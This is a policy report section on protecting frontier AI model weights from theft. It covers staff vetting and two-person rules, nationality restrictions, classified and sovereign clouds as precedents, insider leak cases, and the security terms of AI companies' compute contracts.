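| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
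| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the applicant and references | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring also becomes stricter, from occasional criminal record checks to close observation of everything a custodian does on the protected systems.

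Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort. Changes to the weights or their keys also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want cryptography to enforce this, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

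The rule would cost less than it seems to. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so a pair of custodians takes ten. If 5% of the 35,000 chips in a 100 MW hall need a hands-on repair each year, and each of these 1,750 repairs occupies two custodians for two hours, the repairs would take 7,000 hours of staff time, or about four full-time jobs. Other parts fail too, so the real figure would be higher, but the wages would still be tiny next to chips worth nearly $2 billion. Finding enough people who pass the vetting and accept the restrictions is probably harder than paying them.

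One of the draft's main open questions is whether a private company can vet such people well enough. Applicants fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts. *AI Security Priorities* warns that states already recruit insiders and get their own people hired for remote jobs under false pretenses, and that ordinary background checks may not stop them.

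A company can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, whose job must require classified information. Thiergart and colleagues list three ways around this: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, and new legislation. Clearances don't stop every leak, since Edward Snowden had one, and government involvement would give officials influence over whom an AI company may employ. But the government can see information about applicants that private investigators can't, and its vetting may be the only check that works against an agent recruited by a state. The draft relies heavily on two-person rules partly because private vetting is limited.

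Vetting files are also a target. Around the time Microsoft was developing its escort system, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for federal clearances. A provider that records every technician's debts, foreign relatives and past mistakes is compiling information a spy could use to pressure them. It should store those files as carefully as the keys.

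### Nationality rules

Many of these proposals raise the question of whether foreigners should be allowed near the weights at all. The strongest reason to exclude some of them is that their governments could legally compel them to cooperate. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces. A government may also have leverage over an employee through relatives at home. Export law can be another reason, as when the June 2026 directive made Anthropic cut off its own foreign staff.

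A government's power to compel someone depends more on where they live than on their citizenship. Chinese police can visit an engineer in Shanghai, whatever the engineer's loyalties, but can do much less to a Chinese citizen who has lived in Seattle for ten years. ProPublica describes the December 2025 law as a ban on people based in the listed countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as a ban on citizens of those countries.

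Neither kind of rule stops a citizen who sells secrets, and some of the most damaging American spies, such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, were cleared US citizens. Impostors who apply for remote jobs with a stolen American identity also pass citizenship checks, as does a hacker who has taken over an American's account. The escort program complied with a nationality rule by having an American paste in commands written in China, so the rule gave the Pentagon little protection. The Ding case is weak evidence for such rules because, although Ding is a Chinese national who stole for a Chinese venture, the trial produced no evidence that the Chinese state directed him.

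Nationality rules can also be illegal. US law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over how it combined export-control checks with checks on employees' right to work. Export rules treat those groups the same as citizens, so a "citizens only" rule in an ordinary commercial data hall goes further than export law requires. Such a rule is even harder to apply at a British site, because British law treats nationality as part of race.

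Most people these rules exclude are honest, and many have skills that providers struggle to find. Several cases against academics collapsed under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, and many scientists of Chinese descent said the initiative made them afraid to work in the United States. Such fear can also weaken security, because employees who expect to lose their jobs over a foreign relative will not report that a stranger has contacted that relative.

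An AI company can get most of the benefit with narrower rules. It can bar logins from countries that compel their residents to help the intelligence services, and it can ask everyone in the few jobs with access to the weights about foreign ties and debts, regardless of nationality. Where export law requires the company to separate staff by nationality, it should do so only for the model or machine concerned and record each person's status in advance.

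## Classified and sovereign clouds as precedents

Amazon and Microsoft already run data centers where everyone near the machines holds a security clearance. They serve US intelligence agencies and the armed forces, which have kept secrets on commercial cloud technology since 2014. These clouds are the best available evidence of how long a provider takes to build a separate region and what a determined customer can demand of the provider. Some now also hold the weights of commercial AI models.

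### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In 2012 the CIA invited bids for a cloud that all 17 US intelligence agencies could share. It asked for a copy of the bidder's public cloud, installed on government premises and run by the bidder's staff, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling on the resulting dispute. The CIA put the cost of Amazon's bid at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, but chose Amazon because it judged the technology better. The contract was worth up to $600 million over its first four years, although the press usually reports that sum as a ten-year total.

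The agencies could afford to build their own cloud. A former intelligence official quoted in Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) said they bought one to keep up with commercial technology. Amazon had made more than 200 improvements to its cloud in the previous year, and the agencies expected to get new ones as they came out.

The CIA picked Amazon in early 2013, and IBM protested. GAO partly agreed with IBM in June, but a federal judge overruled GAO in October. Sverdlik (2014), in *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online*, reported that the cloud was working by early August 2014, about 18 months after the award and ten months after the ruling. The contract allowed 270 days to get the first services running, so counting from the ruling, the building work took roughly as long as planned. But Amazon may have had a head start, because the CIA had let it begin work in March 2013 despite the protest,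 according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims.

The CIA's draft contract made the provider responsible for keeping all the software it supplied free of viruses, including any that could reveal data to outsiders. Amazon got the CIA to limit this promise to software that Amazon had written itself. GAO objected only because IBM had not received the same concession. The concession matters to anyone who rents from a large provider, because the CIA could not get Amazon to take responsibility for other companies' code even with $600 million to spend.

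### From one customer to a market

Other classified regions followed slowly (a region is a provider's group of data centers in one area). Amazon opened a Secret region in November 2017, and by 2025 it had two Top Secret and two Secret regions. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became generally available in August 2021 (Washington Technology, *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'*, 2021), seven years after Amazon's. By then the CIA had chosen several companies for the successor to its single-provider contract. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* describes the new contract as larger than the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract.

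Pentagon leaders ordered a faster move to the cloud in September 2017, but the resulting $10 billion contract went to Microsoft and collapsed after a long legal fight with Amazon. The department signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on December 7, 2022, more than five years after the order. The Department of Defense's *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022) sets a shared ceiling of $9 billion but guarantees each company only $100,000. The contract runs for three years, with two optional one-year extensions.

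The companies received little work at first. The first orders, worth up to $3.8 million per company, started on March 24, 2023, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. By 2025, orders totaled $2.7 billion. A Pentagon official told MeriTalk (2025) that about 30% of this was for classified work and another 10% for Top Secret operations. Together, these shares come to about $1.1 billion, a little over half the price of the chips in one 100 MW hall.

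The delays in both cases came mostly from bid protests and lawsuits, which a private AI company renting a data hall does not face. But Amazon and Microsoft could accept the small guarantee because they had already built classified regions for other agencies. A provider asked to build a secure hall for one AI company would want far more money up front.

### How a classified region differs from an ordinary one

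| | Ordinary region | Secret or Top Secret region |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The provider's own standards | Government inspection under the SCIF rules |
| Network | Open to the internet | Air gap, with access only from government networks |
| Customers | Anyone who can pay | Government agencies and approved contractors |
| Provider's staff | Employees around the world | US citizens with a clearance, as a rule |
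| New services | Available at once | Available after separate approval |
| Approval | The provider and auditors it hires | A government official |

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by *Impact Level*. Level 2 covers public and low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data up to Secret. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist. Top Secret systems are outside this scale and go through the intelligence agencies' own process, under a directive called ICD 503. The failure involving Microsoft's digital escorts occurred at Levels 4 and 5, on systems that held unclassified data.

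A draft of the CIA's second contract, the Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work* (2020), defines approval as an official decision to "explicitly accept a defined level of risk". Approval under either process does not certify that a system is secure. The process is valuable because the person who accepts the risk works for the customer and can refuse. In the SL5 draft, by contrast, the AI company certifies its own building.

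The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* also lets testers certified by the National Security Agency imitate a state's attacks on the provider's part of the cloud, at times and places the Pentagon chooses. The testers may play an outsider, an insider or a "nearsider", someone who can touch the hardware but can't log in, such as a data-center technician. Few commercial tests include a nearsider. The provider must also make urgent security changes within eight hours of a government order.

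The same document requires a provider that does not own its equipment to have a contract with the owner that gives the provider unrestricted physical access and lets it make changes quickly. The owner can't end that contract without giving the government 120 days' notice, and the provider can lose its Pentagon work if it loses that control. An AI company has the same problem with its landlord, and these terms don't depend on classified status.

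The vetting rules for classified clouds are less strict than their reputation suggests. Staff with Top Secret access need a new investigation every six years, and staff with Secret access every ten. The SL5 draft calls for repeat checks on custodians of the weights every 13 months, but the people doing those checks would not have access to intelligence files.

All this delays customers' access to new services. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with just over 60 services and its Secret cloud then had 73, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021), while its public cloud had more than 200. The Pentagon's contract requires "commercial parity", meaning the same hardware, services and prices as in the public cloud. The CIA's draft more realistically defines parity as the arrival of new services in the order the government ranks them. Security fixes must also cross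 the air gap, so a flaw already fixed in the provider's public cloud may stay open longer in the classified one.

### AI models behind the air gap

The weights of leading closed models have been in classified systems since at least 2024. In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud, about 14 months after the model's public release. Roughly 10,000 people could in principle use it. That November, Palantir, a defense software company, announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude models in its Level 6 system on Amazon's cloud. The newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had been public for less than five months.

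Anthropic's models then became the only ones the Pentagon could use in classified systems, until a contract dispute in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar some uses for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September. By then, OpenAI's and xAI's models had replaced Claude in Maven, the military's main system for combining intelligence and choosing targets.

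Security approval delays even unclassified military AI. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. An official told Vincent that a commercial AI tool at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the portal couldn't run agents or connect to email.

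A lag of a year or more undoes much of the security benefit. If the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, a 14-month-old model in a Top Secret region is probably no better than one anybody can download. Agencies still get what they are paying for, a safe place to use the model with secret data, but nobody needs to break in to get weights of that quality.

Hosting a newer model in a classified region doesn't make its weights harder to steal, because the developer keeps other copies in the commercial regions that serve the public, and a thief can target those. To protect the weights this way, the developer would have to keep the model only in the classified region and give up selling it to the public.

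### Amazon's plan for government AI

On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. That is about $38 million per megawatt, three to five times the cost of a data center without computing equipment, so it presumably includes chips. Amazon gave no opening date. At the pace Epoch AI found for other large sites, the first halls could open in 2027 or 2028.

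Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts would be a large increase over what agencies have now. At 35,000 chips per 100 MW, that is enough power for about 455,000 chips. Venado, the Los Alamos National Laboratory supercomputer on which OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models, has about 2,500 of Nvidia's older Grace Hopper chips.

Amazon will spread this capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, so each region will probably have much less power than a frontier training site. GovCloud handles unclassified data and has no air gap, so only part of the capacity will be air-gapped. There are two regions of each kind. If Amazon divided the power evenly, which is only a guess, each region would get about 220 MW. The campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic in Indiana is meant to reach 2.2 GW, ten times as much.

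A region of 220 MW could nevertheless train a powerful model. It would hold about 76,000 chips. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second during training, which is plausible for Nvidia's current generation, they would take about 15 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. Companies need their gigawatt campuses mainly for research experiments, larger training runs and serving customers. A classified region therefore has enough power for a single important training run, provided the agencies that normally use it can do without it for two weeks.

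### European sovereign clouds

European governments want protection from a different threat, that of a foreign government ordering an American provider to hand over European data or cut off service. A *sovereign cloud* is meant to prevent this by keeping the data, staff and legal control in Europe. It is not designed to stop a top intelligence agency from breaking in.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, 27 months after announcing it, and plans to invest €7.8 billion there by 2040. The cloud has its own identity system, control plane and billing. Amazon's American parent still owns it, but staff who live in the EU run it through German companies. Amazon says it could keep operating if it lost contact with the rest of the world.

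Microsoft has acknowledged the weakness of such arrangements. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data held by such a subsidiary.

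France's own standard, SecNumCloud, goes further by limiting ownership. A single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than 24% of a qualifying provider, and all non-EU shareholders together no more than 39%. S3NS, which the French defense group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software under this standard. Google can't simply order S3NS to copy a customer's files, though S3NS still depends on Google for updates.

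This protection helps a European AI developer such as Mistral somewhat, because one fewer government can lawfully reach its weights. It does little against spies, because anyone can become a customer, the regions connect to the internet, and requiring staff to live in the EU doesn't reveal which of them work for an intelligence service. An American developer gains even less. US courts can give it orders directly, and US export law would treat its weights as being in the hands of foreign staff.

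American developers should still look at how Amazon built the region, because a hall at SL4 needs the same separate identity system and control plane. Amazon has now built both for commercial customers, outside any classified program. The 27 months are also a realistic guide to the lead time, so an AI company that wants a provider to build such a copy for a site opening in 2029 should order it in 2026.

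### Leaks from accredited systems

The most damaging known losses from American classified systems came from people authorized to use them. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the National Security Agency, copied a vast number of documents in 2013. According to Nextgov, intelligence officials said he should not have been able to access some of them.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to friends on the chat service Discord from 2022 until early 2023. He started by typing out the text and later took printed copies home to photograph. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and had not fully reported it. He is serving 15 years. The building and network worked as designed, and the leaks required no outside hacking.

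The closest parallel to weight theft is the case of Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer who took a large part of the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA found out in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that includes a 2-terabyte weight file. The reviewers could not be more precise because the system did not keep adequate records of user activity. They also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable drives. Schulte received a 40-year sentence in 2024, about 40 times as long as Linwei Ding's for stealing Google's documents.

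These failures were partly due to how the systems were run rather than to accreditation itself. Hardware limits on outgoing data, two-person access and working logs would have stopped Schulte or at least revealed the theft sooner. Weights are also easier to guard than intelligence reports, which are useless unless thousands of analysts can read them. But the CIA employs some of the best security specialists in the world, and its own hackers still used a network without those basic controls because they were in a hurry to build tools. An AI laboratory racing its competitors would also be tempted to skip them.

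The CIA's 2020 draft asks providers to run an insider-threat program with the government that monitors both intelligence agencies' users and the provider's administrators. Few commercial contracts include both kinds of monitoring, so a tenant usually sees only what its own staff do.

### What carries over to frontier training

Classified clouds are a good precedent for running a finished AI model for a limited group, because the software changes slowly, the users are known in advance, and little data has to leave. RAND's proposed inference-only data center relies on the same conditions. Much of the Pentagon's contract would also work between private companies, including the eight-hour rule, surprise tests and the terms for landlords. An AI company can hire good commercial testers, but it would need the government's help to use the NSA's testers.

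Developing new models is much harder to fit into such a region, partly because of hardware. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. If a developer needed 270 days to get each generation approved and running, as the CIA allowed Amazon for its whole cloud, it would have the newest chips for about three months before the next ones came out. Agencies can work with older equipment, but a developer whose rivals install new chips immediately would fall behind. The government could shorten the delay by approving a standard hall design in advance and then checking only what changes. A developer should ask for this before it commits to a site.

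Staffing is a bigger obstacle. A Top Secret clearance has recently taken around eight months and generally requires US citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A laboratory that admitted only cleared citizens would lose many of its best people, some of them to foreign competitors. It could instead limit the rule to the few dozen staff who handle weights and let everyone else work through a narrow interface, which is roughly what the SL5 draft proposes.

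The third obstacle is that researchers read outside papers, download code daily and try many ideas that fail, while a classified network screens everything that comes in. The government official's estimate of 20 minutes against four hours suggests a large slowdown, although it is one person's impression of a portal with missing features. AI agents working inside the enclave could do some of the reading and coding without a connection to the outside. This should reduce the slowdown over time, but nobody has measured by how much.

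The government also has a strong position in the classified route, because it decides who gets a clearance, which companies may stay and what the models may do, as Anthropic discovered. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that the department should never again depend on one model. An AI company that moves its most dangerous model into a government region depends on the government in turn, since it can't easily move the work elsewhere if the two disagree. The company might accept this because the government's vetting and testers are better than anything it could buy, but it should settle who controls the weights before moving them across the air gap.

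## Negotiating the compute contract

An AI company that rents computing power has the most influence over its provider in the weeks before it signs. They mostly bargain over price and delivery dates, but the contract also settles who else may hold copies of the weights, what the provider must do to protect them, and when the AI company may stop paying. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, although both companies have disclosed far more about the financial terms than the security terms.

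### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3, and from January 2023 its Azure cloud ran all of OpenAI's research and products. With no other supplier, OpenAI couldn't threaten to leave if it found Azure's security too weak.

In June 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI added capacity from Oracle by extending Microsoft's Azure platform into Oracle's data centers. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity on new capacity for a *right of first refusal*, which let it match a rival's offer before OpenAI could accept it. Within months OpenAI announced large projects with other suppliers, including Stargate UAE. A right of first refusal can work against security if the existing provider has to match only price and delivery dates, because it can then offer an ordinary hall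 and beat a rival that proposed a shielded one. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published which terms Microsoft had to match.

Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and its API stayed exclusive to Azure. That exclusivity ended on April 27, 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then, and it may now sell all its products through any cloud (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026).

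Microsoft kept one privilege that affects security. According to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Azure gets each new product before any other cloud, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the capabilities the product needs. Read literally, the exception requires both conditions. If OpenAI decided that a new model needed SL4 protection, which Azure can't yet provide, it could argue that security is one of the necessary capabilities. But Microsoft could reply that it has chosen to provide that protection and needs another year. OpenAI would then have to delay the launch or use a site it considers too weak. One more sentence in the agreement could prevent this by counting security among the capabilities and naming who decides whether Azure has it.

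### Copies in a partner's hands

Renting machines from Microsoft exposes OpenAI's weights to Microsoft's staff. Microsoft's license goes further, letting it use the models in its own products until 2032. According to the companies' October 2025 announcement, Microsoft keeps rights to assets including model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them. The license also covers models that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In the announcement, the companies promise "appropriate safety guardrails" for those models but do not define them.

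Once a licensee has its own copy of the weights, the developer's main protections no longer cover that copy. The licensee holds the decryption keys, hires the technicians and chooses the data halls. If the developer later finds the model dangerous and moves its own copies to a more secure site, the licensee's copies stay where they are unless the contract allows a recall.

The October 2025 announcement counts models that OpenAI keeps for internal use as research. Microsoft has separate rights to research, which last until an expert panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. The SL5 Task Force expects developers to keep their most dangerous models inside their own enclaves, so a developer with a license like this one could build the enclave and still owe a partner access to the model inside it. The public terms don't settle whether Microsoft could demand a copy of the weights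 or only the use of the model on OpenAI's machines.

Microsoft's license has been non-exclusive since April 2026, so OpenAI can grant comparable rights to other cloud providers, as PPC Land points out. This strengthens OpenAI's position in negotiations with Microsoft, but each new licensee would be another company with its own copies of the weights.

Resale through a cloud provider has a similar effect. Amazon's Bedrock service offers many companies' models. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own team runs and the model's developer can't enter. Customers like this arrangement because it keeps the developer from reading their prompts, but it also keeps the developer from seeing who has accessed the weights. A reseller could instead pass each request to machines the developer controls, but customers would then have to trust the developer with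 their data, which some of them use a reseller to avoid.

A developer that needs the income from licenses can still limit what they allow. The contract can name the sites where copies of the weights may be kept and require those sites to meet the security standard of the developer's own data halls. It can also provide for separate delivery of each new model, so that the developer can withhold one until the licensee proves that its sites are ready. A developer that grants a general right to "models" through 2032 gives up that option years before anyone knows what the models can do.

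### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's contracts became public when it sold shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it three times in November. On November 18 it priced the shares at $83 each, which was expected to raise about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

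| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
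| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The first three amounts are *minimum commitments*, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic stops trusting a hall and removes its weights, it still has to pay for the hall.

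A security failure releases Anthropic from these contracts only if it counts as a serious breach, which depends on what the provider promised. If the provider promised only to keep the machines running and follow its usual security program, a spy could copy the weights without the provider breaking any promise. The provider also has a right to fix a breach, so it can keep the contract in force by repairing a software flaw or dismissing a technician within the time allowed, although neither step undoes the theft. A careful buyer would have the contract define the loss of weights as a breach that cannot be cured.

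Suppliers that are also investors can punish a customer for withdrawing. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and have promised it more money. Zinner reports that up to $15 billion from Amazon becomes available as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic moved work away from Amazon over a security dispute, it might miss milestones and lose the financing. Anthropic can afford that risk for now, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

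EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion as of the November 10 amendment. About half of this, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. The other half pays for later years, and nobody can yet say how dangerous the models will be then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company also has to arrange capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. The prospectus warns that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

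The published details of the filing on providers' access concern business secrets more than weights. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and use it to compete. They may also put their own computing needs first. A provider learns about Anthropic's business because it runs the machines, which may also let its staff reach the weights. The $567 billion figure is an early count that left out a large part of the later total.

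### When a signed contract opens again

Large contracts change more often than their length suggests because the AI company keeps buying more. Anthropic signed its Google agreement in March 2026 and amended it through October. The minimum spending commitment was about $114.5 billion in the first filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Each time a provider wants a larger commitment, the customer can ask for better security in return.

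According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments were still conditional or open to termination in early November. Some depend on the supplier finding financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. A supplier that misses such a condition will probably ask for more time, which the AI company can grant in exchange for shielding or a separate control plane.

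New suppliers have even more reason to agree on security clauses before the first signature. They can borrow the money to build because a tenant has promised to pay (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Once the lender has approved the lease, it may also have to approve changes, and it will resist any that make the rent less certain. The security clauses should therefore be in the first version the lender reads.

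A supplier's debts can weaken security later. Cape Fear Advisors quotes a warning in the amended filing that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if suppliers can't get outside financing. A supplier in that position has reasons to employ fewer guards and put off repairs long before it breaches any contract term that the customer can measure.

### SpaceX and the 90-day notice

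The SpaceX agreements give Anthropic its easiest exit. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side may cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips under these agreements, at a price that should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns investors that SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

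If Anthropic learned in February 2027 that the site had a serious weakness, it could be free of the first agreement by May, whereas its minimum commitment to Amazon runs for another nine years. Anthropic can also credibly threaten to leave when it asks for improvements. But SpaceX can respond to a demand for stricter security by giving notice itself, and Anthropic would then have 90 days to find other machines for its models. A company in that hurry is likely to accept any site with free capacity, even a poorly protected one.

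Anthropic could ask for unequal notice periods, say 90 days for itself and a year for the landlord. The landlord would want a higher price because it would carry more of the risk. Anthropic evidently pays for flexibility when it has to. According to the amended filing, which doesn't name the seller, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, and such computing power "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

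### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to depend less on its competitors through a program called Anthropic Direct. Other companies will secure the land and power and manage the sites, although Forlini describes the program as Anthropic setting up its own data centers. Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for about $125 billion over five years. By the end of June 2026, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, compared with the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

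The program should improve some layers of a site's security and leave others unchanged. A dedicated facility has the same advantages as a reserved hall in a cloud, including the option of a hardware cap on outgoing data. If Anthropic runs the servers with its own software, which the public descriptions suggest but don't state, the security of the weights would no longer depend on Amazon's or Google's control plane and identity system. It would depend on Anthropic's, and Anthropic has much less experience defending such systems against state hackers.

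Anthropic gains only as much physical control as its contracts provide. The partner still manages the building, so its guards decide who enters, and its technicians may open the servers. These partners will often be younger and smaller than Amazon or Google. Anthropic can compensate by hiring the guards itself or by having only its own staff work inside the protected hall. A partner might agree fairly easily, since it would save on wages, but it would want not to be held responsible for outages that Anthropic's staff cause.

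According to the filing, Anthropic secures data center capacity early and waits to choose chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Waiting lets a company pick a generation of chips with stronger built-in protection, if one exists by then. The building doesn't get this benefit because it is secured early. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of the power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. A building may therefore house four generations of chips, and its security needs to be designed for the model that will run on the last of them.

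Leasing chips gives another outside party a claim on the machines. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has offered up to $42 billion to cover the rent, at 9% interest according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The lease should give the AI company time to wipe every machine before the owner reclaims it, and let the company destroy the drives for a fixed price.

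### Clauses worth paying for

A buyer that takes theft by states seriously would ask for seven things. Few contracts between AI companies and their providers are public, so some AI companies may already have more of the seven than the table suggests.

| Clause | What it costs the provider | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| A named standard with figures | Separate designs, and a risk of breach whenever a figure slips | The Pentagon's cloud contract |
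| Audits and unannounced tests | Staff time, and care to keep testers away from other customers | The Pentagon's contract; European banks' cloud contracts |
| Approval of the design | Little before construction, months of delay after it starts | Leases for buildings made to a tenant's order |
| Limits on staff | A smaller pool to hire from and higher wages every year | Classified clouds; Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud |
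| Prompt notice of incidents | Embarrassment and legal risk more than money | US defense contractors, who have 72 hours |
| Upgrades when a model crosses a threshold | Space, parts and labor held in reserve | No known case |
| Exit after a security failure | Worse loan terms, since the rent is less certain | European banks' cloud contracts |

The security standard named in the contract matters most because the other clauses refer to it. "SL4" alone would be a poor contract term, since RAND defines its security levels in words and the two sides would argue over whether a data hall had reached that level. Numerical limits are easier to enforce, such as a cap on outgoing data in megabits per second or on the minutes a guard may take to answer an alarm. But they go out of date quickly, so the contract needs a yearly review and a rule for who pays for the changes. Microsoft's agreement with G42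 reportedly follows US rules as they change, which leaves the people who write those rules to keep the standard current.

European law already forces cloud providers to accept audits by customers, which providers sometimes say can't work in a shared cloud. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that uses a cloud for critical functions must have a contract that lets the bank and its regulator inspect the provider. The provider must also take part in tests that imitate real attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sign such contracts. An AI company that owes one of them billions of dollars a year should be able to negotiate the rights that a midsize bank gets by law. Yearly inspections won't catch a spy who works at the provider every day, but unannounced tests like the Pentagon's come closer to doing so.

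Design approval has to come first. The tenant needs the right to see and reject drawings before the landlord orders materials, with a deadline for answering so that the landlord can plan. Staff limits burden the provider most at night, when few people are on shift and one absent technician can delay a repair until morning. The buyer can offset this by accepting slower repairs in the protected hall, which does little harm if the computing work can move to other machines.

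The deadline for **incident notice** should run from the provider's first suspicion of a breach, and the provider should hand over its logs at once so that the customer can investigate too. In the 2026 breach at Fireworks, 34 days passed between its discovery and the announcement that the intruder had reached some customers' unfinished weights. If the deadline had run only from a confirmed loss, those customers could have waited for most of that time. The provider's lawyers will object that early notices are often wrong, but they can protect their client by agreeing that a notice admits no fault.

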